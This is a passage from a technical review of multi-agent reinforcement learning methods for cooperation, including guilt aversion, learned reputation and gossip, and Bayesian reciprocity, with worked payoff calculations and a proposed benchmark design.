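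The other remedy, introspection, rewards an agent partly for the payoff it would get against a copy of itself. Let this imagined payoff have weight *w* and the real payoff 1 − *w*. At a ratio of 5, an agent that switches from always refusing to always helping loses 1 − *w* from the real payoff and gains 4*w* from the imagined one, so helping earns it more reward if *w* is above 1/5, whatever other agents do. Introspection therefore changes the game through reward shaping, as guilt does. Anyone reimplementing it will need to check which payoff α weights, because the paper's formula multiplies the real payoff by α, but its discussion describes a higher α as more introspection.

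Introspection alone brought cooperation to at most 75%, because the agents did not always agree on what the labels meant. Under stern judging, treating 1 as good works as well as treating 0 as good, and the learners sometimes split between the two. Fixed agents resolve this disagreement. With introspection, making 5% of the population fixed agents was enough for at least 90% cooperation.

The task became much harder when the learners also had to work out the assessment rule. A randomly chosen third agent judged each encounter and earned nothing for doing so. Without help, the learners ended up defecting. When fixed agents made up half the population, the learners cooperated 30% of the time, and introspection raised this to 80%.

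These learners settled on image scoring three-quarters of the time, despite its flaw. It may be easier to learn because its labels can sustain cooperation only if 1 means good. If agents instead helped only partners labelled 0, any agent that helped would be labelled 1 and so be refused help in its next encounter.

### Scaling an agent's reward by its reputation

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents learn how to rate each other. In their method, LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward), 400 agents on a square lattice each play with four neighbours. Each agent has one policy for choosing whether to cooperate and another for rating its neighbours from 0 to 1. Its own reputation *P* is a running average of its neighbours' ratings, and it learns from

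shaped reward = β*r* + (1 − β)*P**r*

where *r* is its payoff from the game. At β = 0.6, an agent with a reputation of 0 keeps 60% of its payoff, and one with a reputation of 1 keeps all of it.

In one version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, mutual defection gives each 0, a lone defector gets 1.3 and a lone cooperator gets −0.33. If cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors have a reputation of 0, a lone defector's shaped reward at β = 0.6 is 0.78, which is less than the 1 from mutual cooperation. The game again becomes a Stag Hunt, where cooperating is better only if enough neighbours cooperate. The table compares this threshold with the cooperation that Ren and colleagues measured.

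| β | Share of neighbours that must cooperate | Measured cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

Agents needed the shaped reward to cooperate when the temptation to defect was strong. Without it, agents that could see reputations cooperated 95% of the time in a mild Prisoner's Dilemma but never in a harder one, where LR2 agents nearly always cooperated.

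The learned ratings added much less. LR2 produced 82% cooperation in the game above, compared with 80% for image scoring. Simple standing produced 52%, and stern judging produced none. Stern judging probably does badly here because each agent chooses one action for all four neighbours, so it cannot help the good ones while refusing the bad ones.

As printed, LR2's reward for the rating policy adds up how far each neighbour's contribution to the agent's payoff lies above or below the average. This sum is always zero, so a reimplementation would need to give the policy each neighbour's difference separately. Lin and colleagues also found that the released code, by default, adds four times the agent's reputation to its payoff instead of scaling the payoff.

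LR2 works only in small neighbourhoods where nearly every agent uses the reputation term. Cooperation fell from 82% to 1% when agents had eight neighbours instead of four. It fell to 35% when 10% of the agents learned from the plain payoff, and to zero when 30% did. This is a serious weakness when agents have different owners, because any owner could leave the reputation term out.

### Learning the rule and the policy from payoffs alone

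Scaling the reward by reputation also magnifies losses. At β = 0.6, a cooperator that meets a defector loses 0.33 if its reputation is 1 but 0.2 if its reputation is 0. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out this problem and avoid it by leaving reputation out of the reward. Their COOPER agents learn both an assessment rule and a policy from the game's payoffs.

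Each COOPER agent holds an assessment of every other agent, between −1 and 1, which starts at 0. One step goes as follows.

1. The agent receives the assessments held by its neighbours in a social network. A neural network combines them with the agent's own.
2. The game pairs the agent with a random partner. The agent's policy takes its assessment of the partner and an estimate of its own reputation, and outputs a probability of cooperating.
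3. After both have acted, a second neural network revises the agent's assessment of that partner, using their last two encounters.
4. The revised assessment reaches the agent's neighbours at the next step.

Training adjusts the policy using the payoffs, and the gradient passes back through the policy into the two assessment networks. The design does not require a high number to mean "good". Training does not fully match play, because the policy trains on the assessment made after the encounter, which reflects a move by the partner that the agent could not have known when it acted.

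Song and colleagues used the donation game and the Coin Game, with groups of ten agents and episodes of fifty steps. In the donation game, an agent that helped lost 0.3 and its partner gained 0.5. The agents exchanged assessments over a fully connected network, a scale-free network with a few highly connected hubs, or a small-world network, in which most links join nearby agents and a few reach further.

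In the first experiments, a single COOPER agent played among agents that followed fixed reputation rules. It earned more than PPO, LR2, a learner that used stern judging and one with the introspective reward. Among agents that defected unless their partner's reputation was above 0.5, COOPER cooperated until its reputation passed that level, and cooperation then spread through the group. In a mixed group, it cooperated slightly less with partners that would have cooperated anyway.

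Groups of ten COOPER agents cooperated more than groups of PPO or LR2 agents. Cooperation was highest on scale-free networks and lowest on fully connected ones. The gain in the Coin Game was moderate. The next table gives results for the donation game on scale-free networks.

| Agents | Starting assessments | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.56 |
| 10 | Random | 0.48 |
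| 10 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.34 |

Cooperation declined as the population grew, which Song and colleagues suggest may be because gossip takes longer to cross a larger network. Removing gossip lowered cooperation, and removing the reassessment after each encounter prevented it altogether. However, each pair of agents met about five times per episode at every population size, so these experiments do not test cooperation between strangers, and some of the cooperation could have come from direct reciprocity.

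### A learned norm that leaves defection unpunished

On the fully connected network, the agents learned a surprising norm. An agent changed its assessment of a partner by about 1 after each encounter, lowering it after cooperating and raising it after defecting. It cooperated with partners it rated above −0.3 and defected against those below −0.6. Two such agents therefore both cooperate in one encounter, both defect in the next, and repeat the cycle.

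Song and colleagues argue that this is a Nash equilibrium. In their example, agent B defects once against agent A and then returns to the norm, which leaves B's total payoff unchanged. They do not work out what happens if B keeps defecting. The table applies their simplified version of the norm to the two encounters in a cycle.

| B's behaviour | B's payoffs | B's total | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
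| Follows the norm | 0.2, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Defects once, then follows the norm | 0.5, −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always defects | 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Under the simplified norm, A's assessment of B depends on what A did, not on what B did, so A cooperates every other time whatever B does. B therefore gains by always defecting, and the norm is not an equilibrium. The norm leaves out gossip and the effect of an agent's own reputation, and the trained agents may be harder to exploit. But a high cooperation rate in self-play doesn't show whether they are, since none of the agents were trying to exploit the norm. Adding a constant defector to the trained group would test this.

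Agents with few connections on the scale-free network had a similar weakness. They sometimes defected after mutual cooperation but otherwise always cooperated, so they would cooperate every time with a partner that always defected.

### Tracing a payoff back through other agents' opinions

Lin and colleagues ask whether agents can learn reputation-based cooperation from gradients alone, without fixed helpers or extra reward. This is difficult because a donation benefits the donor only indirectly. It affects the recipient's report, which affects the donor's reputation, which affects what a later partner donates. Ordinary learning methods use only the final payoff, which also reflects everything else that happened in between.

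To compute the reciprocity gradient, the learner uses public observations to fit a model of how every other agent donates and reports, then multiplies the slopes along the chain from its own donation to the donation it receives in return. Suppose each extra unit donated raises the recipient's report by 0.8, each unit of the report raises the agent's reputation by 0.5, and each unit of reputation raises the next partner's donation by 0.5. The agent then receives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 units for each extra unit it donates. If donating a unit lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 10, as in most of the experiments, the agent gives up 1 and gains 2. The full gradient adds up the effects of all such chains, including those that pass through third parties.

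In the main experiment, one learner played with two fixed agents, one of which never donated. The other donated more when its own reputation and the recipient's were higher, so the learner had to earn a good reputation and give this agent good reports. Over 20 runs, the learner averaged 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Three standard methods reached 69–80%, using policies that ignored reputation.

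When each agent could donate to each of the others only once per episode, the learner's payoff fell to about 80%. It still took reputation into account when donating in six of seven runs, but its reports became the same for everyone. This setting is the more important test, because reputation matters most when partners do not meet again.

The fixed agents in these experiments already had working assessment rules, so the experiments show that gradient-based learning can find a good response to an existing reputation system, which is easier than building one. That response is not always cooperative. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 and a lone defector gets 5, a learner facing two stern judges averaged 3.62 per round, partly by exploiting partners with good reputations. An agent trained on its own payoff has no reason to cooperate beyond what the reputation system rewards.

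### Gossip over changing networks

COOPER agents gossip over a fixed network, whereas *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) studies networks that change as agents regroup or move. Each agent uses a fixed rule to form opinions from what it observes, then replaces each opinion with the average held by all agents within a certain distance. An agent's reputation, which ranges from −1 to 1, is a running average of the whole population's opinions of it. The agent's learning reward is its payoff plus this reputation.

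In one test, 15 agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma in randomly redrawn groups of five. They cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while agents without reputation learned to defect. The distance over which opinions spread made little difference, perhaps because each agent soon met most of the others.

The added reward can explain this result without any indirect reciprocity. Defecting gains an agent 1 per round in this game, whereas raising its reputation from −1 to 1 adds 2. As long as some partners cooperate, an agent does better by cooperating even if no other agent treats it differently because of its reputation.

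How far gossip spread mattered more in Harvest, which had ten agents. Under the rule, it counted against an agent to eat one of the last two apples in view or to fire the time-out beam at an agent in good standing. Average returns were above 110 with reputation and about 50 without it. Sharing opinions with everyone gave the highest returns and the most sustainable harvesting, but also the least equal earnings. Wu and Silva suggest that agents with bad reputations became targets for the whole population. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the benefit and avoided this inequality.

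### False reports and conflicting opinions

Wu and Silva's model and COOPER both assume honest gossip. When Song and colleagues let agents manipulate the gossip they passed on, cooperation among ten COOPER agents fell from 73% to 47%.

Simple averaging is also easy to manipulate. Suppose four honest agents rate another agent at 1 and a fifth always reports −1. If nobody makes a new observation, one round of averaging lowers the honest agents' opinion to 0.6, and the next three lower it to 0.28, 0.02 and −0.18. Song and colleagues suggest giving each neighbour a trust score that depends on how well its past gossip matched later observations. That would not help in this example, because nobody makes later observations.

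Honest agents can also disagree, and one missed observation can end cooperation between two agents that are both willing to cooperate. Suppose A, B and D use stern judging, but B did not see D refuse to help A. B still considers D good, so when A refuses to help D, B gives A a bad reputation. B then refuses to help A, and A, which considers itself good, gives B a bad reputation.

Game theorists have studied this problem in evolving populations. Wu and Silva cite a proof that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when agents' opinions are statistically independent. They also cite work by Mari Kawakatsu and colleagues on how much gossip a population needs to reach enough agreement.

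Pushing learners to agree only partly solves the problem. Ren and colleagues penalised LR2 agents for giving ratings that differed from those of others. A small penalty produced the most cooperation, but the largest penalty produced the least cooperation when the temptation to defect was strongest.

Image scoring avoids this kind of disagreement because an observer needs no opinion of the recipient. A designer can use stern judging if all agents share the same reliable record, which protects the reputations of agents that refuse to help defectors. If each agent sees only some of the encounters, image scoring may be the safer choice, even though it penalises some justified refusals.

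## Comparing guilt, belief models, reciprocity and reputation

A designer choosing between these mechanisms needs to know what the agents can observe, why they fail to cooperate and what partners they will meet. The table compares the mechanisms for a group of *N* agents. Its last row describes the Bayesian Reciprocator, which combines belief modelling with both kinds of reciprocity.

| Mechanism | What it must observe | What it changes | Failure it repairs | Against a constant defector | Cost per agent as the group grows |
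|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief model alone | Others' actions | Policy | Mistrust | Learns to defect | *N* − 1 zero-order beliefs; up to *N*(*N* − 1) first-order beliefs |
| Guilt penalty | Others' actions and rewards, plus an estimate of their expectations | Reward | Mistrust, and temptation if θ is high enough | Exploited if θ is high, unless guilt depends on the partner's conduct | Up to *N*(*N* − 1) first-order beliefs |
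| Direct reciprocity | The partner's actions and, in Markov games, their effect on rewards | Usually policy | Temptation, if partners meet again | Loses a little, then defects | One record per partner, but punishment is hard to aim in a group |
| Reputation | Third parties' actions or reports | Policy or reward | Temptation, even between strangers | Refuses to help once the news has spread | One shared score per agent, or *N* − 1 private scores |
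| Bayesian Reciprocator | Everyone's payoffs from each option, and the actions it sees | The utility it maximises | Temptation, between agents of its own type | Stops cooperating after a few encounters | Proportional to *N* at best, 2^*N* at worst |

If agents fail to cooperate because they mistrust each other, a belief model or moderate guilt may be enough. If they are tempted to defect, direct reciprocity suits partners that meet often, and reputation suits strangers whose conduct others can see. Guilt can also work between agents that will never meet again and that nobody is watching, because it makes defection itself less rewarding. However, using guilt requires the designer to control the agent's reward.

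The last column counts stored estimates, but a larger group can also make learning harder. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), companies and investors in a simulated market learned from the sum of everyone's rewards. With more than two of each, PPO agents failed to find the best policies for the group, perhaps because they could not tell which of their own actions had helped. A guilt penalty summed over many partners could cause the same problem.

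### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that values a partner's payoff only as far as it believes the partner is like itself. In each game, it chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

*U*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ + Σ *B*ᵢⱼ*R*ⱼ

The sum runs over the other agents, *R* is an agent's payoff, and *B*ᵢⱼ is agent *i*'s belief, between 0 and 1, that agent *j* has the same utility function. An agent that is certain of this gives its partner's payoff the same weight as its own. The formula contains no future payoffs, so avoiding punishment is not the agent's reason for cooperating.

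Suppose Bob can pay 1 to give Alice 3, or keep his money. Giving is worth −1 + 3*B* to him, so he gives if *B* is above 1/3. Bayesian Reciprocators start with *B* at 0.5, which makes them generous to strangers. They divide the remaining 0.5 among the other types they know about. In the simplest experiments, these are a selfish type, which values only its own payoff, and an altruistic type, which values everyone's equally.

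Bob updates his beliefs by comparing what Alice did with what each type would have done in her place, allowing for a small chance of error. The table applies the paper's formula with an error rate of 2.5%.

| What Bob has seen | Alice is like Bob | Alice is selfish | Alice is altruistic | Value to Bob of giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Alice keeps | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.01 | −0.93 |
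| Alice keeps after Bob kept | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Alice gives | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Alice gives after Bob kept | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 | −0.93 |

If Alice keeps her money unprovoked, Bob concludes that she is selfish. If she keeps it after he has kept his, he becomes more confident that she is like him, because a Bayesian Reciprocator would also have kept it. Stern judging uses a fixed rule to separate justified from unjustified refusals, while the Bayesian Reciprocator derives the distinction from the utility function.

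Less attractively, the agent exploits unconditional cooperators once it recognises them, as the last row shows. If Alice gives after Bob has refused her, he decides that she is an altruist and stops giving to her. This keeps the population from filling up with altruists that defectors could exploit, but a designer who wants an agent to treat every cooperator well would have to change the formula.

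To interpret a refusal, Bob must estimate what Alice believed about him, which depends on what she thought he believed about her, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by storing one set of beliefs for each group of agents that saw the same events. Bob and Alice both saw their exchange, so one set covers what each thinks the other believes. If all encounters are private or all are public, the number of sets grows in proportion to the number of agents. If different agents see different encounters, ten agents could need as many as 1,024 sets.

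### Games in which no move has a fixed meaning

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built the Game Generator to test whether their agent could do without a move to copy, which tit-for-tat needs. It creates a new game for every encounter by selecting a decision-maker and one or two other players, then generating random options, which are unlabelled and listed in random order. Each option lowers the decision-maker's payoff, or occasionally leaves it unchanged, and raises another player's payoff by a larger amount. The decision-maker can always do nothing instead. In the main experiments, the decision-maker's average loss was 1 and the other player's gain exceeded that loss by 5 on average, so cooperating usually helped the other player much more than it hurt the decision-maker.

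An agent that infers motives can interpret any choice in these games by working out which types would have made it. Suppose Alice declines to pay 1 to give Bob 10. A Bayesian Reciprocator would have paid if its belief in Bob was above 0.1, so her refusal suggests that she is selfish. If she declines to pay 4 to give him 5, Bob learns much less, because a Bayesian Reciprocator would also have declined unless its belief was above 0.8. For tit-for-tat, somebody would have to decide in advance whether each refusal counts as defection.

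Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of tit-for-tat also evaluates a move by its consequences, but it compares the move with a single cooperative policy. The Bayesian Reciprocator compares the move with what several types of agent would have done given their beliefs, so it can recognise retaliation.

### The evolutionary tournaments

In the Game Generator, populations of ten contained Bayesian Reciprocators, selfish agents and altruists. At each step, one agent copied another's type or occasionally switched to a random type. Agents that earned more were more likely to be copied. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues calculated how common each type would be in the long run.

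| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| The same players meet repeatedly in private, with 2.5% action errors | Bayesian Reciprocators are the most common type if games last at least three rounds |
| The same, with nine rounds and more errors | They beat selfish agents while the error rate is below 30% |
| Players meet only once, but others can watch | They can sustain cooperation with action errors above 20% if enough encounters are public |
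| Players meet once and everyone watches, but observers sometimes misperceive an action | Selfish agents win once the misperception rate reaches 7.5% |

The agent needed no changes to go from direct reciprocity to reputation, because it updates its beliefs the same way whether it took part in an encounter or watched it. It is much more sensitive to misperception than to action errors. All observers see the same mistaken action and can allow for it, but when they perceive the same action differently, their beliefs diverge while each still assumes that the others saw what it saw.

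Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then ran a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 100 agents. The rival strategies were constant defection, unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat, a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, an extortion strategy, win-stay-lose-shift and Forgiver. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its move after a good outcome and changes it after a bad one. Forgiver retaliates once and then returns to cooperation.

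When the Bayesian Reciprocator was absent, win-stay-lose-shift did best among the cooperative strategies if players moved at the same time, and Forgiver did best if they took turns. Defectors displaced these cooperative strategies at error rates above 10%. The Bayesian Reciprocator won with the same settings in both versions of the game and withstood two to three times as many errors. Defectors still won when games were very short or cooperation brought little benefit.

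The tournament favoured the Bayesian Reciprocator, which accumulated evidence over the whole game while its rivals remembered only one round. It also started with a list of every type in the tournament. The results therefore show the combined value of inference, longer memory and a correct list of rivals.

A partner whose type is missing from that list could do better. In the game where the giver loses 1 and the partner gains 3, suppose the Bayesian Reciprocator knows only the three types in the first table. If its partner alternates between giving and keeping, each refusal cancels the evidence from the previous gift. The agent's belief moves between 0.66 and 0.50 but stays above 1/3, so it keeps giving. The partner averages 2.5 a round instead of the 2 it would earn by cooperating, and the agent averages 0.5. A later tournament included every deterministic strategy with one round of memory,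 some of which alternate in this way, but the agent's list then included them too.

### Direct comparisons between mechanisms

Only a few experiments compare different mechanisms in the same environment. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the broadest, in which language models played a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma with scripted partners. The experiment varied each partner's strategy, stated reputation and facial expressions of emotion, including regret. The table lists this experiment with the others.

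| Study | What it compared | Agents | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Guilt, inequity aversion and Pavlov's fixed rule | Mostly learners, in Stag Hunts | Whether guilt overcomes mistrust |
| Rosenstock and O'Connor | Guilty apology and grim trigger | Evolving fixed strategies | Which strategy is likely to spread |
| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | Motive inference, fixed reciprocity and inequity aversion | Evolving fixed strategies | Whether inference withstands noise and new games |
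| Morri and colleagues | Reciprocity, unconditional cooperation and standard learners | Learners, in pairs | What the ability to retaliate adds |
| Song and colleagues | Learned and predefined reputation systems | Learners, in groups | What learning the assessment rule adds |
| Mehta and Shah | Four strengths of guilt | Learners, in pairs | How strongly guilt affects choices |
| de Melo and colleagues | Responses to strategy, reputation and emotion | Language models | Which signals those models act on |

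Rosenstock and O'Connor come closest to testing guilt against reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When apologizing lowered an agent's payoff only slightly, adding grim-trigger agents to the population made guilt more likely to evolve, because they hurt defectors and fakers more than guilt-prone agents. When apologizing lowered the payoff more, grim trigger did so well that guilt became less likely to evolve.

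The nearest equivalent among learning agents is the Stag Hunt test against fixed-rule Pavlov agents. Nguyen and colleagues also compared guilt with inequity aversion on their hunting grid. Both worked about equally well when agents started near the stag, but guilt-averse agents learned to cooperate faster when they started near the hares. Neither comparison involves a partner that gains by exploiting a cooperator.

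The choice of game can also favour one method. Song and colleagues lowered the cost of helping from 0.3 to 0.1 when they compared COOPER with LR2, because LR2 struggled in the harder game. The lower cost gave LR2 a chance to cooperate, but the comparison does not show how large the gap between the two methods would be under a stronger temptation to defect.

In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, the three newer models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. They cooperated in 62% of rounds when the partner had a good reputation and 42% when it had a bad one. Displayed emotion had no significant overall effect. These figures do not rank the mechanisms themselves, because the models received new evidence of the partner's strategy in every round but only a single description of its reputation, given before play.

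No published experiment appears to compare a learning guilt-averse agent with a learned reciprocity or reputation method in the same environment. Evolutionary results cannot replace such a comparison, because they do not always hold for reinforcement learners. For example, networks protect cooperators in evolutionary models, but Ren and colleagues found no such protection among reinforcement learners without reputation. These learners cooperated less than 25% of the time, even when they lost nothing by being exploited.

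### How a defector can reverse the ranking

A calculation shows why such an experiment would need more than self-play. Each of ten agents plays ten rounds of the donation game with every other agent. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2, and 5% of actions are the opposite of what the agent intended. One group consists of guilt-averse agents with a θ of 200 and initial beliefs of one half, so they always try to cooperate. The other group plays tit-for-tat. Constant defectors then replace one or two members of each group. The table gives average payoffs per round.

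| Defectors among the ten | Guilt-averse agent | Defector in that group | Whole group | Tit-for-tat agent | Defector in that group | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | – | 0.95 | 0.79 | – | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.85 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.65 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.54 |

In self-play, guilt-averse agents cooperate 95% of the time, compared with 79% for tit-for-tat agents, which retaliate after accidents. But a single defector among guilt-averse agents earns more than twice as much as they do, so any agent free to change its behaviour would gain by defecting. A defector among tit-for-tat agents earns less than half as much as they do. With two defectors, guilt-averse agents earn less than tit-for-tat agents.

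The whole-group average hides the problem. It favours guilt in every row, because the defectors' gains count towards the total.

### A fair test

The missing experiment should give every agent the same learning algorithm, network size, memory of past rounds and belief model. Agents would use the belief model to compute guilt in one version, to decide when to retaliate in a second, to assess reputations in a third, and only to predict partners in a fourth. A selfish learner would be the baseline. The experiment should also include a version where guilt applies only to cooperative partners, since this addresses the weakness in the calculation above.

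The test should also control for access to rewards, because ToMAGA has access to its partner's payoffs, whereas Reciprocal Q-Augmentation estimates them. Researchers should run it once with everyone's rewards visible and once with every agent estimating the others' rewards.

The way agents meet can separate the mechanisms. *SODE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, isolates reputation from direct reciprocity by using single-round encounters with strangers. The same idea gives three conditions:

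- Fixed pairs play many rounds without outside information, so reciprocity can work but reputation adds nothing.
- Agents meet a new partner each round and can see its record, so reputation can work but direct reciprocity cannot.
- Agents meet a new partner each round and see no record, so only a change in what they value can make them cooperate.

Each condition should include both a Stag Hunt and a donation game to distinguish mistrust from temptation. The Coin Game, which Guo and colleagues have already implemented, would be a reasonable next step.

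Every method should get the same number of tuning trials, and θ, the length of punishment and the weight on reputation should all count as settings to tune. Morri and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately for total reward. Mehta and Shah tuned theirs once, on selfish agents, and kept those settings for every guilt weight, which isolates the effect of guilt but may favour the selfish baseline. Tuning for total reward in self-play would favour a very high θ, as the calculation above suggests. Researchers should therefore tune against a mixture of partners and test against held-out ones, including a constant defector, an unconditional cooperator, a selfish learner, and an agent that earns trust before defecting.

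Four scores are necessary because they can disagree:

- **Cooperation** is the share of cooperative actions, or of cooperative behaviour in a Markov game.
- **Welfare** is the average reward from the environment, without any guilt or reputation term.
- **Exploitability** is how much more a newly trained selfish partner can earn than it would by cooperating.
- **Equality** is how evenly the agents share the rewards.

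*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) counts an agent as robust if it stops cooperating when the evidence shows that its partner is uncooperative. Perfect robustness can lower welfare, however. In an example from *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026), letting exploitability rise from 0 to 0.1 raised welfare from 0.4 to 1.0. Combining exploitability and welfare into one score would hide this trade-off from the designer.

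Ranking agents by equality can also reverse their ranking by welfare. Mehta and Shah's selfish agents had the highest welfare but also the largest gap between the two agents' returns, 2.5, compared with 1.6 at the fitted guilt weight. Common equality indices can be misleading when payoffs can be negative. Morri and colleagues divide the difference between two agents' rewards by their sum and subtract the result from 1. For an exploited cooperator with −1 and a defector with 2, this gives −2 on a scale meant to run from 0 to 1. The poorest agent's return is a safer measure in such games.

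Finally, the test needs many training runs, because learners in a social dilemma often end in either near-total cooperation or near-total defection. Morri and colleagues used five random seeds in their self-play tests, Song and colleagues used six, and Wu and Silva used ten. A method that reaches cooperation in 60% of runs has an 8% chance of succeeding in all of five runs, but less than a 0.01% chance in all of 20. Researchers should report how many runs ended in cooperation as well as the average, since an average cooperation rate of 60% could mean partial cooperation in every run or complete failure in four runs out of ten.

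## Moving from matrix games to richer environments

In a matrix game, a guilt-averse agent has five things that it usually lacks in a richer environment: a label for cooperation, the partner's payoffs, immediate consequences, a full view of what happened, and only one partner. The guilt calculation can fail if any of these is missing. Other mechanisms also work less well outside matrix games. The reputation learner COOPER made only moderate gains in the Coin Game, and reciprocity made no clear difference in CleanUp-Lite.

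### The Stag Hunt on a grid

Nguyen and colleagues moved ToMAGA from the matrix game to a four-by-four grid with obstacles, a moving stag and stationary hares. Both agents see the whole grid, and at each step they move one square or stay put. To catch the stag, they must enter its square at the same time, which gives each of them a reward of 4. An agent that reaches a hare alone gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If both reach hares at the same time, each gets 2. The episode ends at the first catch or when time runs out.

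The experiment compared four kinds of PPO learner, including guilt-averse agents that never updated their estimate of what the partner expected. Agents started either near the stag or near the hares.

| Agents | Starting near the stag | Starting near the hares |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Did not learn to cooperate | Learned to trap hares very early |
| Inequity-averse | Learned to cooperate | Learned to cooperate, but slowly |
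| Guilt-averse, beliefs not updated | About the same as inequity-averse | Learned faster than inequity-averse |
| ToMAGA | About the same as inequity-averse | Learned fastest |

The paper shows these results as curves and gives no averages. The formulas may explain why guilt helped most near the hares. If both beliefs are one half, the partner's expected payoff φ is 2.25, so an agent incurs a small guilt penalty even when both trap hares and get 2 each. An inequity-averse agent incurs no penalty in that case because the payoffs are equal.

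The grid also creates a kind of guilt that the matrix game does not have. When two agents both head for hares, one may arrive first. That agent gets 3, its partner gets 0, and it incurs a penalty of 2.25θ for letting down a partner that was also going for a hare.

In other respects, the social problem stayed as simple as before. The agents receive their rewards at the end of the episode, and the guilt calculation uses only a label for each agent and the four payoffs, as it would in a matrix game. The main thing the grid adds is that PPO has to learn how to hunt.

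### Island and Large-Island

Island has two agents on a ten-by-ten map with a beast that moves around and attacks agents within its range. Each attack reduces its target's energy, and an agent or beast with no energy left dies. Killing the beast earns a reward of 300, while a treasure gives 10 to the agent that picks it up. Agents that attack together kill the beast faster and are less likely to die.

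Nguyen and colleagues added theory of mind and guilt to EDTI, an exploration method with its own extra rewards, and compared the result with plain EDTI. In one test, they fixed the beast in one corner and put the treasures in the opposite one. Both pairs of agents began by collecting treasure, but the guilt-averse pair learned sooner to attack the beast together. The guilt-averse agents also behaved more alike than the plain EDTI agents, one of which found and attacked the beast before the other did.

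The addition also helped when the beast could move and in Large-Island, which has four agents. The paper gives Large-Island's size as four by four, which is smaller than Island's and may be a misprint.

These results provide little evidence about the effect of guilt itself. The comparison did not include agents with theory of mind but no guilt, or agents with inequity aversion, so it cannot show which part of the addition helped. The experimenters also gave the agents a label for each policy at the end of every episode, and an agent counted as cooperative if it had attacked the beast at least once. An agent could therefore attack once, leave its partner to fight while it collected treasure, and still count as cooperative. The labels may also have helped the guilt-averse agents learn that attacking the beast was important, and the plain EDTI agents did not get this help.

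Temptation was also weak, since the beast was worth as much as thirty treasures. Both islands, like the grid game, are variants of the Stag Hunt, so none of these experiments tests whether guilt can stop an agent from exploiting a cooperator when exploitation earns a higher reward than cooperation.

### Finding a label for cooperation

ToMAGA cannot update its beliefs without a label for each policy. On the hunting grid, an agent's catch determines its label, but an agent that catches nothing is labelled "unknown", and the published belief update has no rule for that label. Labelling is even harder in Cleanup, where an agent that is eating apples instead of cleaning may be free-riding or may have just finished its turn at the river.

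Guo and colleagues label policies as cooperators if they were trained on a common reward and as defectors if they were trained on individual rewards, so they do not need to specify what cooperative behaviour looks like. A designer could train a network similar to ToMnet on such labelled policies to recognise cooperators from their behaviour.

The network would have to be fairly accurate. Suppose it recognises a steady stag hunter in only 60% of episodes. With De Weerd's update, the agent's zero-order belief would settle at around 0.6. This is below the 2/3 threshold in the 40/30/20/0 Stag Hunt, so without guilt the agent would usually trap hare even though its partner always hunts stag.

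Guo and colleagues also devised a measure of cooperative behaviour for each game, such as the number of river tiles cleaned or apples left on the map. These measures can mislead. In the open version of Harvest, agents with a strongly altruistic reward left about 38 apples on the map and earned 255, while agents trained on a common reward left 24 and earned 420. The altruistic agents scored higher on cooperation because they left apples that the group could safely have eaten.

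An agent could also judge an action without labels, by how it changes the partner's expected return, as some of the reciprocal agents do. The agent could then compute guilt from only the returns the partner expected and received. However, it would depend even more on knowing its partner's payoffs.

### Unknown payoffs and late consequences

An agent that cannot see its partner's payoffs can estimate them by imagining itself in the partner's place, as some reciprocal agents do. It can also learn the payoffs from experience, but then first-order beliefs can hurt its performance. Von der Osten, Kirley and Miller tested this in *The Minds of Many*, using a game where a group harvests a shared resource that regrows. Each agent chose one of ten levels of effort. Some agents knew the payoffs, while others estimated them with Q-learning. In groups of five that knew the payoffs, agents with first-order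 beliefs did exactly as well as agents with only zero-order beliefs. When they had to learn the payoffs, the zero-order agents did better.

One likely reason is that a first-order agent uses its payoff estimates both to choose its own action and to predict what others will choose, so an error in the estimates affects both the choice and the prediction. A guilt-averse agent cannot avoid this problem by dropping first-order beliefs, because the guilt penalty depends on them.

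Late consequences cause a different problem. As printed, ToMAGA's algorithm learns at the end of each episode and uses the same shaped reward for every step. This is reasonable on a tiny grid, where an episode can end in a few moves. In an episode of 2,000 steps, it would penalize hundreds of harmless steps as much as the one that let the partner down. Discounting the penalty back from the end would not solve this, because at δ = 0.99 a step 500 steps earlier would receive less than 1% of it.

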